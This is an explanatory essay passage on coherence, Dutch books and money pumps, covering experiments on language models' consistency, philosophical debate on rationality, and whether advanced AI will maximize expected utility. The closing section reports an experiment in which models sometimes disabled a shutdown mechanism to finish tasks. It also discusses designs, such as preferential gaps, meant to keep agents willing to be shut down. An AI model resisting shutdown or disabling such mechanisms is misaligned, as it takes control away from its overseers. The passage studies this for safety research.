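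Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several consistent rankings, learned from many authors and raters, and use one of them for each answer. Suppose a model is equally likely to rank three cups of coffee, from best to worst, as A, B, C, or B, C, A, or C, A, B. Two thirds of the time, it will choose A over B, and it will choose B over C and C over A equally often. A trader who keeps offering to swap the model's cup for the one it usually prefers, for a cent each time, will make a sale on two offers out of three on average, even though every answer comes from a transitive ranking. In the experiments, the effective number of rankings varied from one to almost five, depending on the model and the task. For people's answers to the car dilemmas, it was about 2.6.

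Even when a model chooses consistently between descriptions, its choices may be weak evidence of what it does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked models for better work in exchange for outcomes the models had ranked highly. They concluded that coherent preferences in choice tests are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model in other settings.

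### Choices that training never tested

Language models learn from text by people who mostly choose consistently, so they might just be copying that consistency. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by studying agents that learned only from rewards. Each agent learned to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Some then learned to reach a second object in the same way. The first tests used 108 agents that had never been in a maze with two objects at once, though other agents had trained with a second object present.

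Brown and Young then put these 108 agents in mazes with two objects, some with colors and shapes the agents had never seen. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, 100 times each, and recorded which object the agent reached first. To test whether each agent's choices were coherent, they used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a single score for that agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing.

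An agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds, and diamonds to crosses would have lost no reward in training, so selection against cycles can't explain this result. More likely, the agents learned to be drawn to certain features, shape more than color, and the total attraction of each object's features placed all the objects on a single scale. Coherence can therefore be a by-product of a simple way of choosing, as it would be in an animal that always heads for the stronger smell.

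Coherence didn't determine which goals the agents had. Features of the first object kept some of their value after an agent had learned to pursue the second, and reversing the order of training could change the final ranking considerably.

### Dutch books against language models

Several recent studies test language models' credences instead of their preferences. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning from fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events, such as the next day's return falling within a certain range. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model couldn't see its other answers.

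In one case, the probabilities for two neighboring ranges were 0.4000 and 0.3833, but the probability for the combined range was 0.8167. This is the same mistake as in the bets on Ann and Bob. A trader limited to buying or selling a total of one $1 ticket, split among the three events, can make a sure profit of 1.1 cents. On average, the largest sure profit under this limit was 0.2 cents for the most coherent model and 20 cents for the least coherent.

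The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). We would expect this if training for accuracy removes incoherence, but better models might simply be better at both. A 2025 experiment by Chandak and colleagues, reported in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), is stronger evidence. They trained models on the results of real forecasts, and the models became harder to exploit even though consistency was not a goal of the training.

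The results also depended on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. In one model, which they studied in more detail, the sure profit almost disappeared when they asked all 14 questions together. This fits Rabinowicz's point that an incoherent agent is exploitable only if it decides on each offer separately. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made the model's forecasts less coherent, and some remarks multiplied the sure profit by ten. Random variation wasn't the main cause, since 95% of the answers were the same in all five repetitions.

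It is less clear whether reasoning before answering makes models more coherent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence and, by Andrews's account, found widespread violations, but fewer in models that reasoned at greater length. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally break Bayes' rule when they update on new evidence, but do far better if they can reason and run code. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) found that models gave lower confidence to the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. In its tests, written reasoning and training on people's ratings made the confidence figures more useful but not coherent. These results are compatible, because a model may learn to calculate correctly within one problem without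 keeping its answers to separate questions consistent.

### Why a perfect predictor of text can be exploited

Training on text may even favor some kinds of incoherence. Dragonevskiy proves this for a simple case. In it, half of a collection of texts is by an author who always asserts some claim, and the other half is by an author who always denies it. The first author uses writing style 1 in 80% of texts and style 2 in the rest, and the second author does the reverse. The correlation between style and author, ρ, is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

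By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first author wrote a text is 0.8 if it is in style 1 and 0.2 if it is in style 2. A perfect predictor of these texts will therefore give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a question in style 1 and 0.2 after one in style 2. In general, the two probabilities are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2. A trader can buy a $1 ticket on the claim for 20 cents by asking in style 2 and sell one for 80 cents by asking in style 1. The payoffs cancel, so the trader keeps 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

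The model could avoid this by answering 0.5 in both styles, but it would then be worse at predicting text. It would need an average of 1 bit to identify what an author asserts, compared with about 0.72 bits for the perfect predictor. More data or a larger model would not remove the inconsistency, because training never compares the model's probabilities for the same claim in the two styles.

Dragonevskiy accepts the objection that a perfect predictor makes no mistake by responding to style, since style is evidence about the author. The problem arises when people treat a prediction about what an author will write as a credence in the claim itself. A user's choice of language or format is no evidence about the height of a mountain, but the model has learned to respond as if it were. Someone who thinks inconsistency comes first can therefore say that the model has coherent beliefs about texts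 but incoherent beliefs about mountains, though others might deny that it has any beliefs about mountains.

The theorem covers only training on text, and real models receive further training before release. Dragonevskiy therefore measured four released models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The test he had specified in advance pooled several kinds of logical relation within a single question format, and it showed negligible incoherence. But when he later compared Russian yes-or-no questions with English true-or-false questions, he found that a trader limited to one ticket could make a guaranteed profit averaging 15 cents from the smallest model and about 6 cents from the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but very incoherent about the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers. This pattern resembles the theorem's prediction, but he found it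 only after looking at the results.

### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy next added a trader to the training that could exploit the model by betting on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats. A program calculated the trader's best bets, and training penalized the model for the profit from them as well as for factual errors.

In the first experiment, which used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, two of the four runs collapsed. The models became hard to exploit, but their credences no longer tracked the truth, and they answered questions about chains of comparisons no better than chance. A model can end up like this by giving every statement a credence of 0.5, or by giving extreme credences that agree with each other but not with the facts. The trader can't penalize either pattern, because neither guarantees it a profit.

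Dragonevskiy therefore added a penalty, which he calls an anchor, on the squared error of credences in statements known to be true or false. Eight of the next ten runs met his standard for stability. The table shows the sure profit, averaged over the runs, available to a trader limited to one $1 ticket. The figures for negations are medians over statements, and those for formats are means.

| Training | Profit from negations | Profit from two formats |
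|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 28 cents | 12 cents |
| Facts and anchor | 12 cents | 14 cents |
| Facts, anchor and trader | 0.15 cents | 4 cents |

The anchor alone removed more than half of the profit from negations, as we would expect if training for accuracy favors coherence. But only the trader reduced the profit from using two formats. Accuracy on new factual questions was about the same with the trader (85%) as without it (83%).

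The effect also spread to a relation the trader had never bet on. Training on facts alone made the model's comparisons less transitive, but adding the anchor and the trader made them more transitive. Dragonevskiy repeated the main experiment with Phi-3.5, a model from another family, and again found large reductions. Phi-3.5 also remained much harder to exploit than its control when he worded negation differently, though not quite as hard as with the training wording.

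One of four runs with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed under the original settings. Four further runs with a weaker trader's penalty or a stronger anchor did not collapse, but four runs are too few to show that these changes reliably prevent it.

Low exploitability can also be misleading in models that never faced a trader. The released model with 7 billion parameters gave nearly every statement a credence close to 0 or 1. Nobody can exploit a credence of 1 in a statement and 0 in its negation, even if the statement is false, so part of the model's apparent coherence was just extreme confidence. However, the one model from another family was confident about real facts but much less so about invented ones.

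### When coherent predictions help

The tests so far mostly compare credences held at one time. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) apply a further requirement to models that update on new data: a model's current prediction should equal the average of the predictions it expects to make later.

Delia, who may get drunk and overrate kebabs, fails this test. Her credence that kebabs are healthy is 0.7. If it will stay there unless she gets drunk, her expected credence at 10 p.m. is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74. A bookmaker can exploit the difference in three steps:

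1. Sell her a £1 ticket on kebabs being unhealthy for 30 pence, her current price.
2. Pay her 26 pence, the price she expects to put on that ticket later, for a promise to pay whatever her price turns out to be.
3. At 10 p.m., buy an identical ticket from her at her new price.

The last payment to Delia equals what she owes on her promise, and the two tickets cancel. She loses 4 pence whatever happens.

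The bookmaker can't increase the stakes forever if Delia must always have enough money to pay out on everything she has sold. Let D be the largest difference between the current and the expected later probability of any event. If she starts with £1 and trades a tickets, she has 1 − aD pounds left and may owe up to a pounds. So a can be at most 1/(1 + D), and her sure loss is at most

D / (1 + D)

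of her starting money. Reason and colleagues prove that no other series of trades at her prices can guarantee a larger loss. For Delia, D is 0.04, so she can lose about 3.8% of her money.

They also tested whether such incoherence matters when nobody exploits it. A model that can choose its next data has to estimate which data will improve its predictions most. Several standard formulas for this give the same answer when the model is coherent. In 1,000 simulated problems with eight kinds of approximate model, two of these formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model. But the harm from a disagreement was unrelated to the model's incoherence and depended mainly on its accuracy. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, yet a disagreement did nearly nine times as much harm to one as to the other.

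Incoherence can still make a given model perform worse. In another experiment, a simple regression model used one of the formulas to choose its data and ended up with worse data than random choice would have given it. With the other formula, the same model did almost as well as an exactly coherent one. Making its predictions more coherent also steadily reduced its losses. Training could therefore favor coherence in systems that choose their own data, even if nobody trades with them. But the more coherent of two different models won't necessarily make better decisions, since a perfectly coherent model can rest on badly wrong assumptions.

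### Exploitation as a cause

Only Dragonevskiy's experiments compare training with and without an exploiter while keeping everything else the same. They show that exploitation can cause coherence, at least in small models and for the bets that the trader can make. This doesn't establish that exploitation made existing language models as coherent as they are, since the trends that Mazeika and colleagues found arose without a trader. The maze agents are even harder for the selection-first view to explain, because training would not have penalized inconsistent choices between the objects.

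The collapsed runs are a problem for the view that coherence, defined as offering no sure profit, is a sufficient standard for beliefs. A model with a credence of 0.5 in every factual claim and its negation offers no sure profit on those pairs, although it has learned nothing about the facts. The runs also show that selection against exploitation can reward an agent for uninformative credences, unless something else rewards accuracy.

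Unlike a real trader, Dragonevskiy's faced a model that couldn't refuse a bet, look ahead or remember earlier offers, so the model could become less exploitable only by changing its credences. An agent with those abilities might instead learn to recognize traders, or to follow a rule like Thornley's, and keep its incoherent credences or incomplete preferences. The experiments also didn't include rival models that gained or lost resources from one round to the next. To test whether rivalry has any further effect, researchers could train some copies of a model alone, some against a trader and some among rivals, and then present them all with new kinds of offers.

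## What coherence norms can ask of a single agent

Dragonevskiy made his models more coherent by adjusting their credences in training. A person who discovers their credences are incoherent has to decide whether to do anything about it, and the answer may depend on who else is around.

### One gardener in three settings

Suppose a gardener named Gwen always has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. Mending the shed is worth $5 to her in any weather, but she values it at $6 because she adds 0.6 × $5 for rain to 0.6 × $5 for no rain. She may therefore choose it over a job she knows is worth $5.50 and lose 50 cents. If she does this one day in fifty, she loses an average of one cent a day. To become coherent, she would have to spend time worth 5 cents a day checking her credences against each other.

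If Gwen lives alone, she loses only the cent. If a bookmaker with no rivals visits her every day, she also buys a ticket on rain and a ticket on dry weather for 60 cents each. Together the tickets pay a dollar, so she loses 20 cents on them. If many bookmakers visit, they undercut one another, much as competing traders did for Laibson and Yariv's consumers, and the two tickets cost her a little more than a dollar, say $1.01.

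| Setting | Daily waste at work | Daily loss on bets | Yearly loss | Yearly gain from becoming coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 cent | None | $3.65 | −$14.60 |
| One bookmaker | 1 cent | 20 cents | $76.65 | $58.40 |
| Competing bookmakers | 1 cent | 1 cent | $7.30 | −$10.95 |

With these figures, becoming coherent pays only if Gwen faces the single bookmaker and he visits on more than one fifth of days. If he visits on a share q of days, she loses 1 + 20q cents a day, which exceeds 5 cents only when q is above one fifth. But it is cheaper for her to stop betting on the weather. That avoids the 20-cent losses and leaves a loss of one cent a day, too little to justify the checking. The danger of exploitation therefore gives her a good reason to refuse bets and a much weaker one to change her credences.

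On the inconsistency-first view, Gwen's credences are equally faulty in all three settings, so the norm applies to her even as a hermit. That doesn't mean she should spend $18.25 a year correcting her credences. Armendt allowed that other considerations can outweigh the norm, and time is one of them.

The no-arbitrage-first view applies most clearly when Gwen faces the single bookmaker, who makes a sure profit from her. When she is alone, nobody can make that profit. A defender might say that the norm covers the prices she would accept if someone offered them, but if Gwen is alone, she has no obvious reason to care about an imaginary bookmaker's profit unless it is a symptom of some other fault. In the competitive market, she would still accept losing prices, but her access to better ones keeps anyone from profiting, so the market satisfies the norm while Gwen remains incoherent. The norm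 also doesn't count the 50 cents she sometimes wastes on the shed, because nobody else gains them.

The selection-first view predicts that in a village of gardeners who all deal with a single bookmaker, people like Gwen will fall behind those who check their credences. If bookmakers compete, it predicts that the checkers will fall behind by 3 cents a day. Neither prediction gives Gwen a reason to act unless the selection pressure affects her and she wants what it rewards. If selection favored gardeners with many children, for example, that alone would give her no reason to have any.

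### Whether there is reason to be coherent as such

Philosophers have asked whether someone like Gwen also has a reason to be coherent that doesn't depend on her surroundings. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip distinguish structural rationality, which is about whether a person's attitudes fit together, from substantive rationality, which is about whether the person responds well to evidence and other reasons. Gwen's failure is structural because we can see that her credences clash without knowing anything about the weather. To criticize someone's belief in astrology, by contrast, we would normally have to look at the evidence.

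Kiesewetter and Worsnip doubt that exploitability explains structural irrationality. If someone believes they ought to see a dentist but doesn't intend to go, their attitudes clash, yet there is no obvious way to exploit that person with bets. The example favors the inconsistency-first view, but it doesn't show that anyone has a reason to avoid such a clash for its own sake.

Kolodny (2005) argues in *Why be rational?* that there is no general reason to comply with rational requirements. One of his arguments concerns "bootstrapping", in which an attitude that someone shouldn't have gives them a reason to adopt another. Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If rationality required Ali to believe that he can fly, and he had a reason to do whatever rationality required, his delusion would give him a reason to believe it.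 Kolodny also finds it unclear what the reason to be rational could be, and observes that people usually believe things because the evidence seems to support them, without treating rational requirements as reasons.

According to Kolodny, people feel pressure to be rational because of their beliefs about such reasons. If Gwen thinks that her barometer supports a credence of 0.4 in dry weather, she will feel that she should lower her credence in it from 0.6. In later work, Kolodny argued that reasons for single attitudes can also explain why coherence appears to be required. Evidence that supports a credence of 0.6 in rain does not support 0.6 in dry weather, so at least one of Gwen's credences is a mistake by itself. On this explanation, she should change whichever credence her evidence does not support. If she only had to be coherent, she could instead lower her credence in rain and ignore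 the barometer.

The explanation has trouble when the evidence permits more than one credence. Suppose it permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in rain, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 in dry weather. Gwen could then have credences of 0.61 and 0.40, each permissible on its own, and pay $1.01 for two tickets that together return $1. A defender of Kolodny's approach can reply that the evidence permits only one exact credence, or that Gwen should have a range of credences in such cases.

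It is harder to give a similar reply about intentions and preferences. Fogal and Risberg, in *Coherence and Incoherence*, describe Selim, whose reasons for drinking coffee are exactly as strong as his reasons against. He could reasonably intend to drink it or intend not to, but if he has both intentions, something has gone wrong. The coffee drinker's cyclic preferences may be another such case, because no evidence settles how much sugar someone should like.

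Worsnip therefore defends requirements that apply to combinations of attitudes, which philosophers call wide-scope requirements. Such a requirement forbids Ali only from combining his beliefs about Superman with a belief that he himself can't fly. He can comply by giving up the belief that he is Superman, so his delusion doesn't commit him to believing he can fly. Kolodny denies that all rational requirements have this form. Forming an intention because you believe you ought to act seems more rational than dropping that belief because you lack the intention, yet a wide-scope requirement permits both.

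Worsnip (2018) also proposes, in *What is (In)coherence?*, that attitudes are incoherent if anyone who holds them all must be disposed to give up at least one when fully aware of them. On this view, the disposition is part of what it is to hold the attitudes. The student in Lichtenstein's interview is a useful test case. After a round of the money pump, he agreed that his prices and choices didn't fit together, but saw changing a price as a way to look rational. If he had no disposition to change any of his answers, Worsnip would have to say that they didn't all express real preferences. That is plausible for the student, since people's prices often seem to reflect a poor method of pricing. It is less plausible that a philosopher who knowingly accepts a contradiction because they reject standard logic doesn't really believe it.

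Even if this account is correct, Gwen can ask why she should remove the clash. Some philosophers answer that people must be coherent to govern themselves, or for others to understand them. But Gwen seems to manage both with credences of 0.6 and 0.6. Others hold that the clash is itself a reason to change, but Kolodny thinks this makes a fetish of coherence. The inconsistency-first view can therefore easily criticize the hermit's credences, but it needs a further argument to show that the hermit ought to revise them.

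### Attitudes that neither fit nor clash

The debate so far treats coherence as the absence of incoherence. Fogal and Risberg object that this leaves out a third possibility. Compare three sets of preferences:

- strawberries over apples, apples over cherries, and strawberries over cherries;
- strawberries over apples, apples over cherries, and cherries over strawberries;
- strawberries over apples, *Star Wars* over *Star Trek*, and talking with people over talking with parrots.

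The strawberry, apple and cherry preferences fit together in the first list and clash in the second. The preferences about fruit, films and conversation do neither. Fogal and Risberg explain the difference by how attitudes support or oppose one another. Preferring strawberries to apples and apples to cherries supports preferring strawberries to cherries, and opposes preferring cherries to strawberries. A set of attitudes is coherent to the extent that its members support one another, and incoherent to the extent that they oppose one another. A large set can be both to some degree.

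Fogal and Risberg suggest working out what some attitudes support by imagining that there were excellent reasons for them and asking what else those reasons would favor. Excellent reasons for the first two fruit preferences would also be reasons to prefer strawberries to cherries. On this account, coherence is connected to reasons even when a person has no good reason for any of the attitudes. Fogal and Risberg leave open whether people have a reason to be coherent.

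If they are right, being safe from exploitation is at most a sign that an agent's attitudes don't conflict. A trader can exploit the cycle among the fruits, but has no similar way to exploit the preferences that fit together or the unrelated ones. Selection against exploitation would therefore not, by itself, produce agents whose attitudes support one another, because an agent could also become safe by having fewer opinions.

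The owner who has no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album violates the completeness axiom, but doesn't have two attitudes that oppose each other. Under Fogal and Risberg's distinction, the missing preference seems neutral rather than incoherent, so an argument against cyclic preferences need not apply to it.

### Will advanced AI maximize expected utility?

For AI, the practical question is often what a future system will do, whether or not it has a reason to be coherent. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines a common argument that it will act as if maximizing expected utility. The core of the argument has two premises, and Bales adds a third because the conclusion matters only if it helps with prediction:

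1. Exploitability: if an agent's preferences violate one of the four expected utility axioms, someone could offer it trades that guarantee a loss.
2. Avoidance: advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Informativeness: knowing that an AI system acts as if maximizing expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

Bales rejects all three. The argument from exploitability fails because there is no true money pump for continuity. An AI system that regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad would violate continuity, but a swindler who promised to prevent such suffering for £100 might not get the money, because the system would consider whether the swindler was lying and whether £100 could do more good elsewhere. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work for predicting AI behavior, but doesn't defend this at length. The rules that protect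 agents with preferential gaps are a good reason to doubt it.

Bales argues against Avoidance by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Developers will work hard to make AI systems competent, competition will favor the best ones, and AI may help improve its successors. All this should make systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be. But an exploiter has to know the system's preferences and be able to offer the right trades. A determined opponent can often use fraud, threats or better information instead, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect a system against those.

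Effort spent on coherence could instead go toward other abilities, such as understanding the stock market better. Following expected utility theory exactly is also computationally intractable if a system distinguishes possible states of the world finely enough. Bales adds a less obvious drawback that arises if an AI system designs its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and makes the successor coherent by having it prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to trade C for A, which the original system considers worse than C.

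Organizations under competitive pressure don't always remove cycles either. On a board of three, Alice and Bob might prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol Y to Z, and Carol and Alice Z to X. The board will then have cyclic preferences if it decides by majority vote. Many companies vote this way and survive, presumably because others rarely exploit such cycles or because voting has other advantages. Bales acknowledges that this is only suggestive. An AI system that makes millions of trades with strangers might meet exploiters far more often than a board does.

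A weaker version of Avoidance survives these objections. Pressure against exploitation should push AI systems toward behaving like expected utility maximizers, mainly in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This matches Gwen's case, in which coherence was worthwhile only when the bookmaker came often.

### Coherence and goals

Informativeness fails because any behavior maximizes some utility function. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back. The agent's preferences need not be cyclic, because it might value a banana most at one time, a carrot at the next, and an apple after that.

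Rohin Shah used the same fact to argue that coherence doesn't entail goal-directedness. Goal-directed behavior, in Shah's intuitive sense, includes acting similarly across situations and accumulating resources. As Grace reconstructs the objection, a robot that only twitches on the floor could have a utility function that gives 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to anything else. The robot would satisfy the axioms but pose little danger. People worry that advanced AI might pursue harmful goals competently, and the axioms don't imply that it will have such goals.

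Grace accepts that the entailment fails, but argues that coherence can still change what behavior is likely. An observer can invent a utility function for the robot, but that doesn't mean the robot has it. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once the couple resolves the conflict.

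In Grace's example, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 instead of $5 and still can't attend morning classes. Someone could describe the assistant as preferring this series of purchases. But if it wants to save the user money and get them a good membership, it has a reason to change how it weighs price against quality.

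AI Impacts lists what such a change would require if nobody intervened. The system must detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to make correcting the inconsistency a priority, respond to the loss by wanting to become coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. These conditions are hard to meet. Gwen, for example, could detect her mistake, but in the competitive market the loss would be too small to matter. Grace also notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

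Grace thinks that, on the whole, a more coherent system would also be more goal-directed. A company that keeps replacing its chief executive with someone who has different priorities will waste effort starting and canceling projects, so settling on one set of priorities would make it more effective. A system that begins with ordinary aims, such as earning money or getting clicks, is also more likely to end up pursuing those aims consistently than to end up content to twitch.

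This seems right for systems whose aims conflict. It is less clear for another of Grace's examples, a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. Grace expects the creature to settle on a single price, such as twelve. But if lowering the price within that range doesn't make the creature want the ball, it has a preferential gap, which it may be able to keep without wasting anything.

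The steps from exploitation to goal-directed AI therefore need different kinds of support.

| Step | Link needed | What supports or limits it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that violates an axiom is open to a sure loss | Logical | Depends on how the agent chooses; fails for continuity and can fail for gaps |
| Advanced AI systems will come to avoid such losses | Causal | Training or rivals must make avoiding them worth the cost |
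| A system that satisfies all four axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility | Logical | Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem |
| The system will pursue recognizable goals | Causal | Depends on what its training leads it to want |

### Agents that accept being shut down

If coherence arguments don't show that an agent must have complete preferences, designers might leave gaps in them on purpose. Thornley, writing as EJT, proposes using such gaps to keep AI systems willing to be shut down. The aim is a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise does its work well.

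*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an experiment that gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would lead to a shutdown. Models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Most models tested were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which models are supposed to prioritize over user messages. The experiment doesn't show that the models were maximizing expected utility, since a system with inconsistent preferences can also favor finishing a task.

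Thornley's theorems show why the shutdown problem is difficult for an agent that satisfies the usual axioms. Such an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers to keep running, and try to cause the button to be pressed if it prefers to shut down. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

To be useful, a robot that fetches coffee, for example, must prefer bringing two cups to bringing one. Suppose its preferences are also complete and transitive. If it is indifferent between shutting down and bringing one cup, it must prefer bringing two cups to shutting down, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button when two cups are available. If it is instead indifferent between shutting down and bringing two cups, it must prefer shutting down to bringing one, so it has a reason to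 get someone to press the button when only one cup is available.

A preferential gap removes both incentives. The robot can prefer two cups to one but have no preference between either and shutting down. Thornley wants such an agent to follow the rule of never sacrificing anything to change its chances of running for a longer or shorter time. The robot would still work for the second cup, but wouldn't put any effort into guarding the button. Thornley argues that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute failed to solve the problem in 2015 because it considered only agents with complete preferences.

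An observer could distinguish this robot from one with complete preferences. In Thornley's test, an agent swaps A for B, then B for A, but declines to swap A for an improved version of B. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would take the improvement. The robot can choose this way and still follow the rule that protects agents with preference gaps from money pumps, so it could be willing to shut down without becoming exploitable.

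That establishes only that the design is possible. It will keep people safe only if training produces the gaps and nothing later fills them, and both are causal questions. Wentworth and Lorell's argument about missed pizza toppings suggests that a designer may want to complete a system's preferences to improve its average results. A common training method may also push toward completeness. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually make people choose between two of a model's answers, even when people find the two incomparable. Someone with no preference may choose differently on different days, which looks irrational if one assumes that their preferences are complete. Such data don't directly record gaps, so they are a poor way to teach a system to have them.

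Benavoli and colleagues propose another solution to the shutdown problem, which gives up continuity. An instruction to shut down would take absolute priority over the robot's other work, so no amount of coffee could make up for disobeying it. Without that instruction, the robot would prefer to keep running. Continuity is the axiom without a true money pump, so this design doesn't expose the robot to a sure loss either. But if the robot applied the priority to chances as well as certainties, it would give up any amount of coffee to reduce the probability of disobedience by one in a trillion. Its designers would have to let it ignore some small risks, because otherwise it might never fetch the coffee.
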